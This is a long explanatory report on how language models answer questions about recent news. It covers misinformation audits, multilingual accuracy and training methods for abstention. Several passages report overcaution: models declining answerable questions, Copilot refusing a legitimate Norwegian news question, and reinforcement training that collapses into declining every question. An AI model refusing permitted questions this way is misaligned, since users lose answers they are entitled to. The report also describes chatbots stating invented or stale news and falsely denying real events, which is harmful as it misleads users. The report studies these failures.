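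Users seem to find unnecessary caveats annoying. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which it described as a response to user feedback. That model can search the web, so many of its caveats about old information may have been pointless. A developer who used the same style in an app without search could remove dates that users need.

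Refusing has a cost too if it sends people to worse sources. The calculation above gave abstention a value of zero, but its real value depends on where the user goes next. If that value is *v*, the model should answer when

*p* > (*c* + *v*) ÷ (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 3, a pointer worth *v* = 0.5 raises the threshold from 75% to 87.5%, so a model that is 83% sure of the prime minister's name should send the user to the government's website. If the user is likely to end up on a site full of rumours, *v* might be −0.5, which lowers the threshold to 62.5%, so the model should give the name.

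NPR's results suggest that "search the web" is weak advice for disputed news. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant results on its first page repeated the false claim, and an AI tool as failing when it did not challenge the claim in any way. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Someone told only to search may therefore first read an AI summary that is worse than a chatbot's answer.

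Google objected that the test queries were rare and unrepresentative, which is a reasonable objection for everyday questions. A search for a prime minister's name will seldom lead to foreign propaganda. Still, a model can easily name the electoral commission or the national broadcaster instead of telling the user to search.

### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, and its audits offer a rough way to compare refusing with answering. Its *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) calls this a "structural tradeoff" that came with real-time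 web search.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

*Results from NewsGuard. For both Augusts, the last column is what remains after the other two.*

Whether the chatbots got better or worse over the year depends on *c*, the harm done by a wrong answer relative to the good done by a right one. For every 100 questions, they gave 14 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones in August 2025 than a year earlier. The change was an improvement only if *c* was below 14/17, or about 0.8. Someone who thinks that spreading a falsehood does at least as much harm as debunking one does good should prefer the 2024 results.

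NewsGuard also reports a broader fail rate, which counts declining to answer as a failure equal to repeating a falsehood. That rate fell from 49% to 35%. Kalai and colleagues argued that this kind of scoring rewards models for guessing.

The audits are weaker evidence about refusals than they appear. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that between the audits, developers got chatbots to answer more questions and also gave them access to the web. Some of the new errors could come from unreliable pages the chatbots found, a problem that a model without search would not have.

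The results also vary greatly from month to month. The 20% in the table for July 2025 comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots. The rate of false claims then rose by 15 points in one month, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the whole year. Each audit uses current false claims, and some are probably harder to debunk than others. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% in January 2026. Unanswered questions declined much more steadily, so the evidence that chatbots became more willing to answer is stronger than the evidence that they became less accurate.

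Chatbots did better in the test with NPR, which used data from July 2026. The six tested debunked the false claims about three quarters of the time. NPR and NewsGuard asked each of them 30 questions in English, based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned actors had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots and questions differed from those in the regular audits, so the result doesn't establish a trend. It does show that products with internet access can answer nearly everything and still be right most of the time, even on questions meant to mislead them.

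A model without search should not copy that willingness to answer. In one question, NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026, and all six chatbots corrected the premise. A model whose training data ends in April 2026 has no record of the attack, so its best reply is that it doesn't know whether anyone attacked the monastery or who did it. That reply would probably count as a failure under NewsGuard's broader fail rate.

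## What changes with the language and country of the question?

NPR and NewsGuard asked their questions in English, as researchers usually do. A model without search may do worse in other languages or on questions about countries that the international press seldom covers. There are three likely reasons, and researchers have measured only part of each.

| Possible reason | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
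| Less text about the country | Models recall fewer past events from poorer countries | Their knowledge of those countries also ends earlier |
| Fewer fact-checks | Some chatbots with search correct themselves, often citing a fact-check | Models without search repeat more old false stories where fact-checks are scarce |
| Less training in abstention | Methods for deciding when to abstain work less well in languages with little text | A model that declines in English may invent news in Hindi or Swahili |

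### Less text about a country

Some languages have far more training text than others. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one web collection has 300 GB of text in English and 0.3 GB in Hausa, a major West African language.

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects knowledge of the news. It asked nine models, through APIs and without search, about events from 2015 to April 2025, drawn from 22 countries and a general "World" category. All nine models had training data reaching past 2022, but even on events before 2023, accuracy for nine of the countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, with a largest gap of 40 points. Accuracy rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) and had little to do with its population.

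The language of the question usually mattered less than the country. The researchers translated the questions about 16 countries into a main local language, and in ten of them average accuracy changed by less than 3%. The big drops were in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). The researchers used an AI model to translate, so bad translations may account for some of the drop. For most of the other languages, a user would gain little by switching to English, because the model lacks the facts in either language.

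This test shows thinner knowledge. It doesn't show an earlier effective cutoff, but a rough calculation shows why one is likely. Suppose a model reliably learns of a resignation once 100 articles have mentioned it. An American cabinet member's resignation reaches 100 articles within hours. If a minister's resignation in a small country appears in 20 articles a month, it takes five months, so the model's knowledge of that country would end about five months earlier. Nine months after the general cutoff, its information about the country's prime minister would be about 14 months old. By the earlier formula, the chance that the name is still right would drop from 83% to 75%.

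Nobody seems to have measured this gap country by country. Pęzik and colleagues plan country-specific versions of their dated questions, starting with Polish news. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested open models such as Aya-32B on everyday knowledge in several languages and found that accuracy generally fell as the questions became more contemporary. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that a model's knowledge ends sooner in one language than in another.

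### Do models invent more in smaller languages?

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), the largest comparison, suggests not. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, and eleven small open models answered them without search. A separate detector then compared each answer with the article and flagged the word fragments that looked hallucinated.

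Detectors make mistakes, so the researchers corrected the count:

hallucination rate = (*P* × *H*) ÷ (*R* × *N*)

*H* is the number of flagged fragments and *N* is the total number of fragments. *P* is the share of flags that are correct, and *R* is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags. If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 fragments, 80% of those flags are correct, and it finds half of all hallucinations, the estimate is 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1,600 hallucinated fragments, or 16%.

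The models' average rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the amount of web text or the size of the Wikipedia edition.

This is evidence, though perhaps weak, against the simplest version of the "less text" account. The questions came from long, well-edited articles, so they covered subjects already documented in that language, which is often not true of local news. The researchers also had human annotations to check the detector in only five languages, all large, so the figure for Sindhi depends on test data that GPT-4 wrote.

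Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, reached a different result with English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Hallucination rates were consistently higher in the languages with less text, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination. The study covered only four languages and counted faulty answers rather than faulty fragments. Its detection software was designed to check an answer against a supplied passage, so the result may reflect errors in reading more than errors in recall. Neither study asked about events after the models' cutoffs.

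### Declining in one language and answering in another

If most of the sample conversations that teach a model to say "I don't know" are in English, the model may not learn to say it in Bengali. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng et al., 2024), the first study of this question, tested whether methods developed in English for deciding when a model should abstain also work in other languages. With the open model Aya-13B, the methods were 8.4% less accurate on average in languages with little available text.

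Their remedy was to have the model propose an answer, criticize it in several related languages, and then decide whether to abstain. This improved the accuracy of the decisions by up to 9.2% in the smaller languages. But the criticism can be poor in languages the model knows badly. A successor, *CausalAbstain* (2025), therefore compares the criticism's effect on the decision with the direct effect of the question. If the direct effect is at least as large, the method ignores the criticism and keeps the original answer. It also takes a vote across languages.

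No published experiment seems to have tested whether the same model declines to give today's headlines in English but supplies them in Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. The closest evidence, from tests by Almeida and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Qwen2-72B lost more accuracy outside English than any other model, largely because it declined to answer much more often. Sabiá-3, a model trained mainly on Brazilian text, declined unusually often even on events from before its cutoff. For some users, the problem may therefore be that models decline too often. A developer has to test each language to find out whether a model declines questions it could answer or answers questions it should decline.

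### Same-day news in six languages

The most detailed comparison of languages on fresh news comes from the Stanford test of six chatbots that could search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers took 25 questions from each of six BBC services. Local journalists run these services separately, so the Hindi stories are not translations of the English ones. Each question asked for one detail, such as when and where a Lamborghini crashed in Kanpur, and offered five answer choices.

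| Chatbot, with search | English (US and Canada) | French (Africa) | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 82.0% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
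| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 54.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Average | 91.3% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

*Results from Suzgun and colleagues.*

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, while scores in the other four languages were within about 2.5 points of English. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots did poorly on in any language, but this explains only part of the gap, because Hindi scores were still lower on education stories alone.

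The main cause seems to be that searches for Hindi questions returned English pages. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. Across all six languages, nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English. In one example described by Stanford HAI, a chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in Delhi would get.

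With search switched off, the accuracy gap between English and Hindi largely disappeared. Accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Accuracy in Hindi was near 60%, and GPT-5 lost only about 15 points there. The main finding about language, that accuracy is lower in Hindi, therefore doesn't apply to a model without search, at least on questions like these.

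A score of 60% on news from after the cutoff also overstates how well a model can answer questions about that news. Random guessing would score 20%, and a model can often rule out the less plausible options. People who ask about the news don't supply options. In a one-day test with search on, removing the options lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points overall and by 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic. A model that had to write its own answers without search would very probably do far worse.

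Suzgun and colleagues also mention that answers may depend on who is asking. In experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026), chatbots gave less accurate answers to users described as having weaker English or coming from outside the US, and some models refused to answer these users more often.

### False premises in the same test

For four days, the researchers changed one detail in each question from the US and Canada set. One altered question was about Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. It asked what share of the plan's policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from a different organisation. The options included 53% and a sixth choice, "Insufficient information to answer".

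| Chatbot, with search | Correct answers | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

*Results from Suzgun and colleagues, 100 questions per chatbot.*

On unaltered questions from the same days, these four chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's score of 19% is close to the 17% expected from random guessing, and the model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

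Grok 4 came first even though it often failed to notice the error. The researchers attribute its rank to searches that found the right facts anyway. A model without search can't make up for a missed error this way, but it could do well on questions like the one about Project 2025 by always choosing "Insufficient information to answer", which is close to the neutral reply recommended earlier for claims it can't check. The test used only English, so it can't show whether false premises mislead models more in Hindi.

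### What journalists found in 14 languages

For a wider range of languages, the main source is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All four could search the web, but the study did not record which answers used search. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters asked each assistant the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and asked it to use their own reporting where possible.

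The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and Gemini's rate of 72% raised that figure a great deal. Many of these problems have no direct equivalent in a model that offers no sources. Accuracy problems, which were significant in 20% of answers, are more relevant to such a model.

The report doesn't give results by language and warns that the study was not designed to compare them. Across its 23 sets of answers, one for each combination of broadcaster and language, the share with a significant problem ran from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 8% to 40%. Each set has about 118 answers, so if the true rate of significant problems were 45% everywhere, chance would put nearly all of the sets between 36% and 54%. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but they could still come from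 stricter journalists or from broadcasters' websites that are harder to search. In the report's only direct comparison, assistants left out links to sources significantly less often when they answered in English.

Outdated information was among the most common errors. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. Deutsche Welle, a German broadcaster, got these answers when testing in English, so they are not evidence of a language problem. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT said in Swedish that he led the Catholic Church. Copilot made the same mistake in Dutch, in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

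The free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when all three men held those posts. Its answers are what the model would have given from its weights. A model without search would probably make this kind of error too, and make it more often.

The assistants also produced false denials in smaller languages. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of eight days, but when asked in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. In Georgian, Perplexity found nothing on one broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. A small outlet skips many foreign stories, so a story's absence from its website is even weaker evidence that the event didn't happen than its absence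 from a model's English training text.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. In one refusal, Copilot called the topic "off-limits" when someone asked in Norwegian about the Frosta case, a major story in Norway about a doctor accused of abusing patients. This was probably a safety filter rather than abstention, but the user still got no answer to a legitimate question.

### The fighting between India and Pakistan

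On 7 May 2025, India attacked targets in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and four days of fighting followed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Dheeshma, 2025) describes users flooding Grok and Perplexity with requests to check viral posts and getting confident wrong answers. According to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict*, Grok identified old video from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base. It also said a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes.

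These cases come from the region, but it isn't clear that they were in its languages. One Grok reply from that month, quoted by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, is in English. Both chatbots could also search, so their mistakes don't show what a model would say from memory. A model without search would have a harder time, because identifying such footage usually means finding an earlier copy, which it can't look for. It should say that it can't tell when or where the video was filmed.

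The news media made similar errors. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) reports that Aaj Tak, a Hindi television channel, presented 2023 footage of Israeli air strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan. Aaj Tak's website was the most cited Hindi-language source in the Stanford test. A chatbot that relies on local outlets instead of English Wikipedia may therefore pick up different errors, and the same reports may end up in a later model's training data.

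Fact-checks can counteract this if they exist in the right language. In a trial, the British charity Full Fact found 39 major errors by AI models in five months. Some models gave corrected answers days later, often citing the charity's articles, while others kept repeating the error. Fact-checks can help a model without search only with stories from before its training cutoff.

### A request for local news in Hindi

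Suppose someone in Sundarpur, an imaginary district town in northern India, asks a model without search, "आज सुंदरपुर की क्या ख़बर है?" ("What's the news from Sundarpur today?"). The model might reply:

> "आज सुबह ज़िलाधिकारी मीना वर्मा ने सुंदरपुर में 4.2 करोड़ रुपये से बने पुल का उद्घाटन किया।"
>
> ("This morning District Magistrate Meena Verma opened a bridge in Sundarpur that cost 42 million rupees.")

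The reply is fluent and invented. Someone reading in English could check a made-up interest-rate cut in a minute, because hundreds of sites would have reported a real one. A real bridge opening in Sundarpur might appear only on the district page of one printed newspaper, so finding nothing online would not show that the story was false. No fact-checker is likely to look into the story. A second chatbot with search might not settle it either, since Suzgun and colleagues found that the failures in Hindi often involved village incidents and local administration.

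The user could go and look at the bridge, but most people would not for a routine news item. Searching for the name could also mislead them, because Meena Verma might be a real official who has since moved to another district, and the results would then seem to support the story.

A better reply would be:

> "मेरे पास आज की ख़बरें देखने का साधन नहीं है, और मेरी जानकारी लगभग अप्रैल 2026 तक की है। सुंदरपुर की ख़बरों के लिए आकाशवाणी का प्रादेशिक समाचार बुलेटिन सुनिए या किसी हिंदी अख़बार में अपने ज़िले का पन्ना देखिए। सरकारी घोषणाओं के बारे में ज़िला प्रशासन के दफ़्तर से पूछिए।"
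>
> ("I have no way to see today's news, and my information goes up to about April 2026. For news from Sundarpur, listen to the regional news bulletin on Akashvani or look at your district's page in a Hindi newspaper. For government announcements, ask the district administration's office.")

A model can safely name Akashvani, India's public radio network, from memory because the network has existed for decades. For the other two suggestions, the model gives only a type of source, since it may not know which newspapers still cover the town. Suggesting more than one source also helps if an outlet gets a story wrong, as Aaj Tak did. The model could recall national English-language sites more easily, but they would seldom mention Sundarpur.

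The reply contains no web addresses, because a model can invent them as easily as it invents headlines. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced convincing links to pages that did not exist, including pages on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted the stories.

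## How can a model be trained to answer this way?

A model asked about Sundarpur will reply that it has no access to today's news only if training or instructions have made that reply more probable than one about the invented bridge. Developers can give the model good replies to copy, show it pairs of better and worse replies, score the replies it writes, or train it to criticise replies that use information from the wrong period. Most published experiments use small open models and ordinary factual questions, so applying their results to news takes some inference. Unless noted, the models below had no web search.

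### Examples of "I don't know"

Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on chosen examples. If the examples contain only questions and their correct answers, it can make fabrication worse, because the model also learns to answer confidently when it doesn't know. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) therefore labelled the examples by whether the model already knew the answer. They had each of three early open models, the largest of them LLaMA-13B, answer every training question once. They then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't, and fine-tuned each model on all of its labelled examples.

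The tests used questions that contradict common sense or mention made-up concepts. On one set, LLaMA-7B refused 97% of the questions after this training, compared with 18% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9% before any fine-tuning, even though those two versions were told in the prompt that they could refuse. Questions about news are harder, because a question like "Why did the prime minister resign last week?" looks normal whether or not anyone resigned.

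A variant of the method can be used without knowing the correct answers. The researchers asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original method did, but it would miss outdated answers. A model whose training text ends in April 2026 would probably name Anna Berg as prime minister all ten times, so the training example would include "I am sure", and only a comparison with a current source would reveal the error.

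The original method also keeps the answer in the reply, so a model trained this way might respond to a request for headlines with five invented ones and then "I am unsure". Later researchers used "I don't know" in place of answers that the model didn't know. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this only for questions that the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts, which avoids training the model to withhold facts that it sometimes recalls.

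### Pairs of better and worse replies

A preference pair consists of one question and two replies, with a label for the better one. In a widely used method, direct preference optimization, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(*b*₁/*b*₀) − ln(*w*₁/*w*₀)])

Here *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the probabilities of the better reply before and during training, *w*₀ and *w*₁ are those of the worse reply, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. The constant β controls how strongly the method limits changes to the original model. Pairs suit this problem because the worse reply can show the exact fault to avoid, whether that is an invented answer, a stale answer or a needless abstention.

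In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to invented events from 2030 to 2035, including a football World Cup, a British election, earthquakes and tornadoes. They gave three small models synthetic news articles about these events, then trained the models on preference pairs. They mainly aimed to teach new facts, but 40% of the pairs about events taught the models to abstain.

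In some of those pairs, the question is about a detail that the articles never gave, such as the temperature on the day of a disaster. The preferred reply says what the model knows about the event and declines to give the detail. In other pairs, the question is about an event that isn't in the articles. Roughly half of these events are dated between 2030 and 2035, and the rest in 2036 or later, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2035. The rejected reply always confidently makes up an account of the event. The preferred reply says that the model has no record of the event or, if the event is dated after the cutoff, that the date is past the cutoff.

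The two cases need different replies because a missing record is evidence only about the period that the training text covers. Saying "I have no record of that" about a later event would encourage a false denial. For a model whose information ends in April 2026, similar pairs might look like this:

| Question | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Anna Berg resign in 2024? | "I have no record of that, and she was prime minister in April 2026." | "She resigned over the budget." |
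| Why did Anna Berg resign in October 2026? | "That is after my information ends, so I don't know whether she did." | "She resigned over the budget." |
| Did Anna Berg resign in October 2026? | "That is after my information ends, so I can't confirm it or rule it out." | "No, she is still prime minister." |
| Who won the 2023 election? | "Anna Berg's party won it." | "I can't answer questions about current politics." |

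*Illustrative pairs.*

The third row is an addition to the published recipe. Zheng and colleagues train the model not to deny events it has read about, but their pairs for events after the cutoff reject only invented answers. A developer worried about another case like Maduro's capture would need to add pairs that reject false denials of such events. The pairs in the last row keep the model from abstaining on questions it can answer, and Zheng and colleagues used many pairs of this kind.

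They then tested the models on 258 questions that called for abstention:

| Model | Declined before training | After event training | After event and general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |

*Results from Zheng and colleagues, after training on 542 invented facts.*

The gains are small, and Olmo got worse. The comparison puts the trained models at a disadvantage, because the untrained models had no data about the 2030s and could safely decline every question about them. The trained models had to separate events in their training data from very similar ones that weren't in it. The score also measures only whether a model abstained, so the reply "I have no record of that" would get full credit for an event in 2037. The results therefore don't show whether the models learned the distinction between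 the two replies.

In a smaller experiment with Llama, raising the share of abstention pairs from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 6.2%. The order of the data had an even larger effect. When the researchers switched between event pairs and general pairs at every training step, the model declined just 3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 83% when they switched every 100 steps. They suspect that mixing at every step dilutes the abstention examples. When the model was trained on the articles without any preference training, it declined about 1%. A developer who updates a model with newer text may therefore have to teach abstention again.

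### Scoring right answers, abstentions and errors

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and the training software makes high-scoring ones more probable. Wei and colleagues used a version that samples several replies to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose one reply is "I don't know" and another is an invented fact. If both score −1 because neither is right, the model can't learn from that comparison to prefer "I don't know". If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, it is above the average and becomes more probable.

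Their reward was therefore 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts into practice the penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They compared it with other kinds of training on CRAG, a set of factual questions:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieval | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 45% | 15% | 47% |
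| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 29% | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples | 26% | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| Reward for right answers only | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| Three-way reward | 39% | 16% | 45% | 70% |

*Results from Wei and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the others.*

The last column helps show whether the model declined the right questions. If it had declined at random, its accuracy on the remaining questions would have stayed at 47%. With the three-way reward, accuracy rose to 70%, while right answers fell by about one percentage point. With the "I don't know" examples, accuracy fell to 40%, so either the model declined the wrong questions or the fine-tuning damaged its recall.

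### How a penalty can go too far

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for "I don't know" while a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions and tested them on about 100 others. Only the relative spacing of the three rewards affects the best choice. Each setting is therefore equivalent to giving abstention 0, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer the penalty in the second column:

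| Reward for "I don't know" | Equivalent penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

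*Results from Jha and colleagues. The second and third columns are calculated.*

In the top row, answering is the better choice when the chance of being right is above 25%. Random guessing among four options already gives that chance, so neither model had a reason to decline. In the bottom row, Granite declined every question, which was probably slightly more than the reward justified. Declining every question earns 0.30 on average, while the mix of replies in the row above would have earned about 0.32 under the same reward. With so few test questions, that difference could be chance.

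Every penalty in the table was less than twice the value of a right answer, but the earlier calculation for a printed textbook assumed that an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Training a weak model with a penalty of 9 might teach it to decline every question. A developer could instead train with a milder penalty and set a stricter threshold in the application.

*KARL* (2026) describes how such a collapse happens. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores best. Soon every reply in a group may be "I don't know". The scores are then all equal, so no reply is above average, and learning stops before the model has tried the right answers it could have found. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of these failures as a caveat to penalising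 errors. Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse with the same three rewards, so the outcome must also depend on the model and the questions.

Two newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. In *TIAR* (2026), if the model gets a share *p* of its attempts right, abstaining earns 1 − 2*p*, which is 1 for a question the model never gets right and −1 for one it always gets right. An attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering and abstaining still earn the same at *p* = 50%, but the difference between them at other values of *p* is twice as large as when abstaining always earns 0. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that can search, gives 1 − *p* for abstaining and 0 for an error. It also changes the reward during training when the model starts abstaining too often or too rarely.

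A gentler approach gives a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an open admission of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. A model could then earn full marks by declining every question, but training also discourages large changes from the original model, which favours keeping the answers it is sure of. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, after this training, abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. During training, the grading software checks the model's replies against retrieved text.

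### A reward for questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about who held a position or was in a relationship with someone at a given time. Some had no right answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, after her divorce. The models had no search tool, but in most experiments the researchers gave them a document containing the relevant facts. The task was therefore mainly to detect a gap in a text, whereas a model asked for today's news has to detect a gap in its own knowledge.

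The researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, since reinforcement learning failed without this step. During reinforcement learning, the model earned 2 points for an exactly right answer, 1 for a correct "No Answer", less than 1 for a partly right answer, and 0 for an error or for declining to answer unnecessarily. The trained model, which has 1.5 billion weights, gave exactly right answers to 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o.

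Abstention was much less stable. When 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, the model largely ignored the option of declining. When the share was 50%, it declined everything. The rewards help to explain both results. Suppose that the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart and gives an exact answer to a share *p* of the answerable ones. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, then

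average reward for always declining = *u* × 1

average reward for always answering = (1 − *u*) × 2*p*

At *u* = 12.4%, answering is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 7%. At *u* = 50%, ignoring the partial marks, *p* must exceed 50%, which such a small model probably could not achieve. A developer could cause the same collapse by filling the training data with questions about this morning's headlines. The data also needs many questions with stable answers, and something, such as a date, that lets the model tell the two groups apart.

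### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstaining is an all-or-nothing choice, but a model can also state how confident it is. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Damani and colleagues (2025) combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, a reward of this kind is

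reward = *a* × *y* − *b* × (*q* − *y*)²

When *a* and *b* are both 1, a model with an 83% chance of naming the right prime minister scores 0.69 on average if it gives its confidence as 83%, and 0.66 if it gives 100%. The difference is far larger for an invented headline with a one in 150 chance of being right, which scores about −0.80 on average with a stated confidence of 90% and roughly 0 with less than 1%.

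The same paper finds that correctness must have more weight than honest confidence. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, for example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% earns −0.06 on average. The model would score higher by naming someone who obviously isn't prime minister and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

This method avoids the abstention trap because the model always answers. For news that is also a drawback, since the model can still give an invented headline, even if it marks it "1% confident". The application would have to replace answers below some level of confidence with an abstention. It could also turn middling scores into phrases such as "if my information is up to date".

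### Learning to criticise answers from the wrong period

Another approach trains the model to judge whether somebody could have known an answer on a given date. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, used questions such as how one would describe Twitter if today were 1 May 2015. A valid answer must leave out Elon Musk's purchase of the company and its renaming to X. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, and it wrote a critique and a verdict on whether the answer used only information available by the cutoff date. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to produce the same critiques. In the tests, the fine-tuned models answered without writing a critique first.

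| Method, Qwen2.5 7B | Answers that revealed the later outcome |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 77% |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 56% |
| Fine-tuning on suitable answers | 36% |
| Asking the model to check itself | 30% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 22% |
| Critique training | 0.75% |

*Results from Ding and colleagues, averaged over cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event.*

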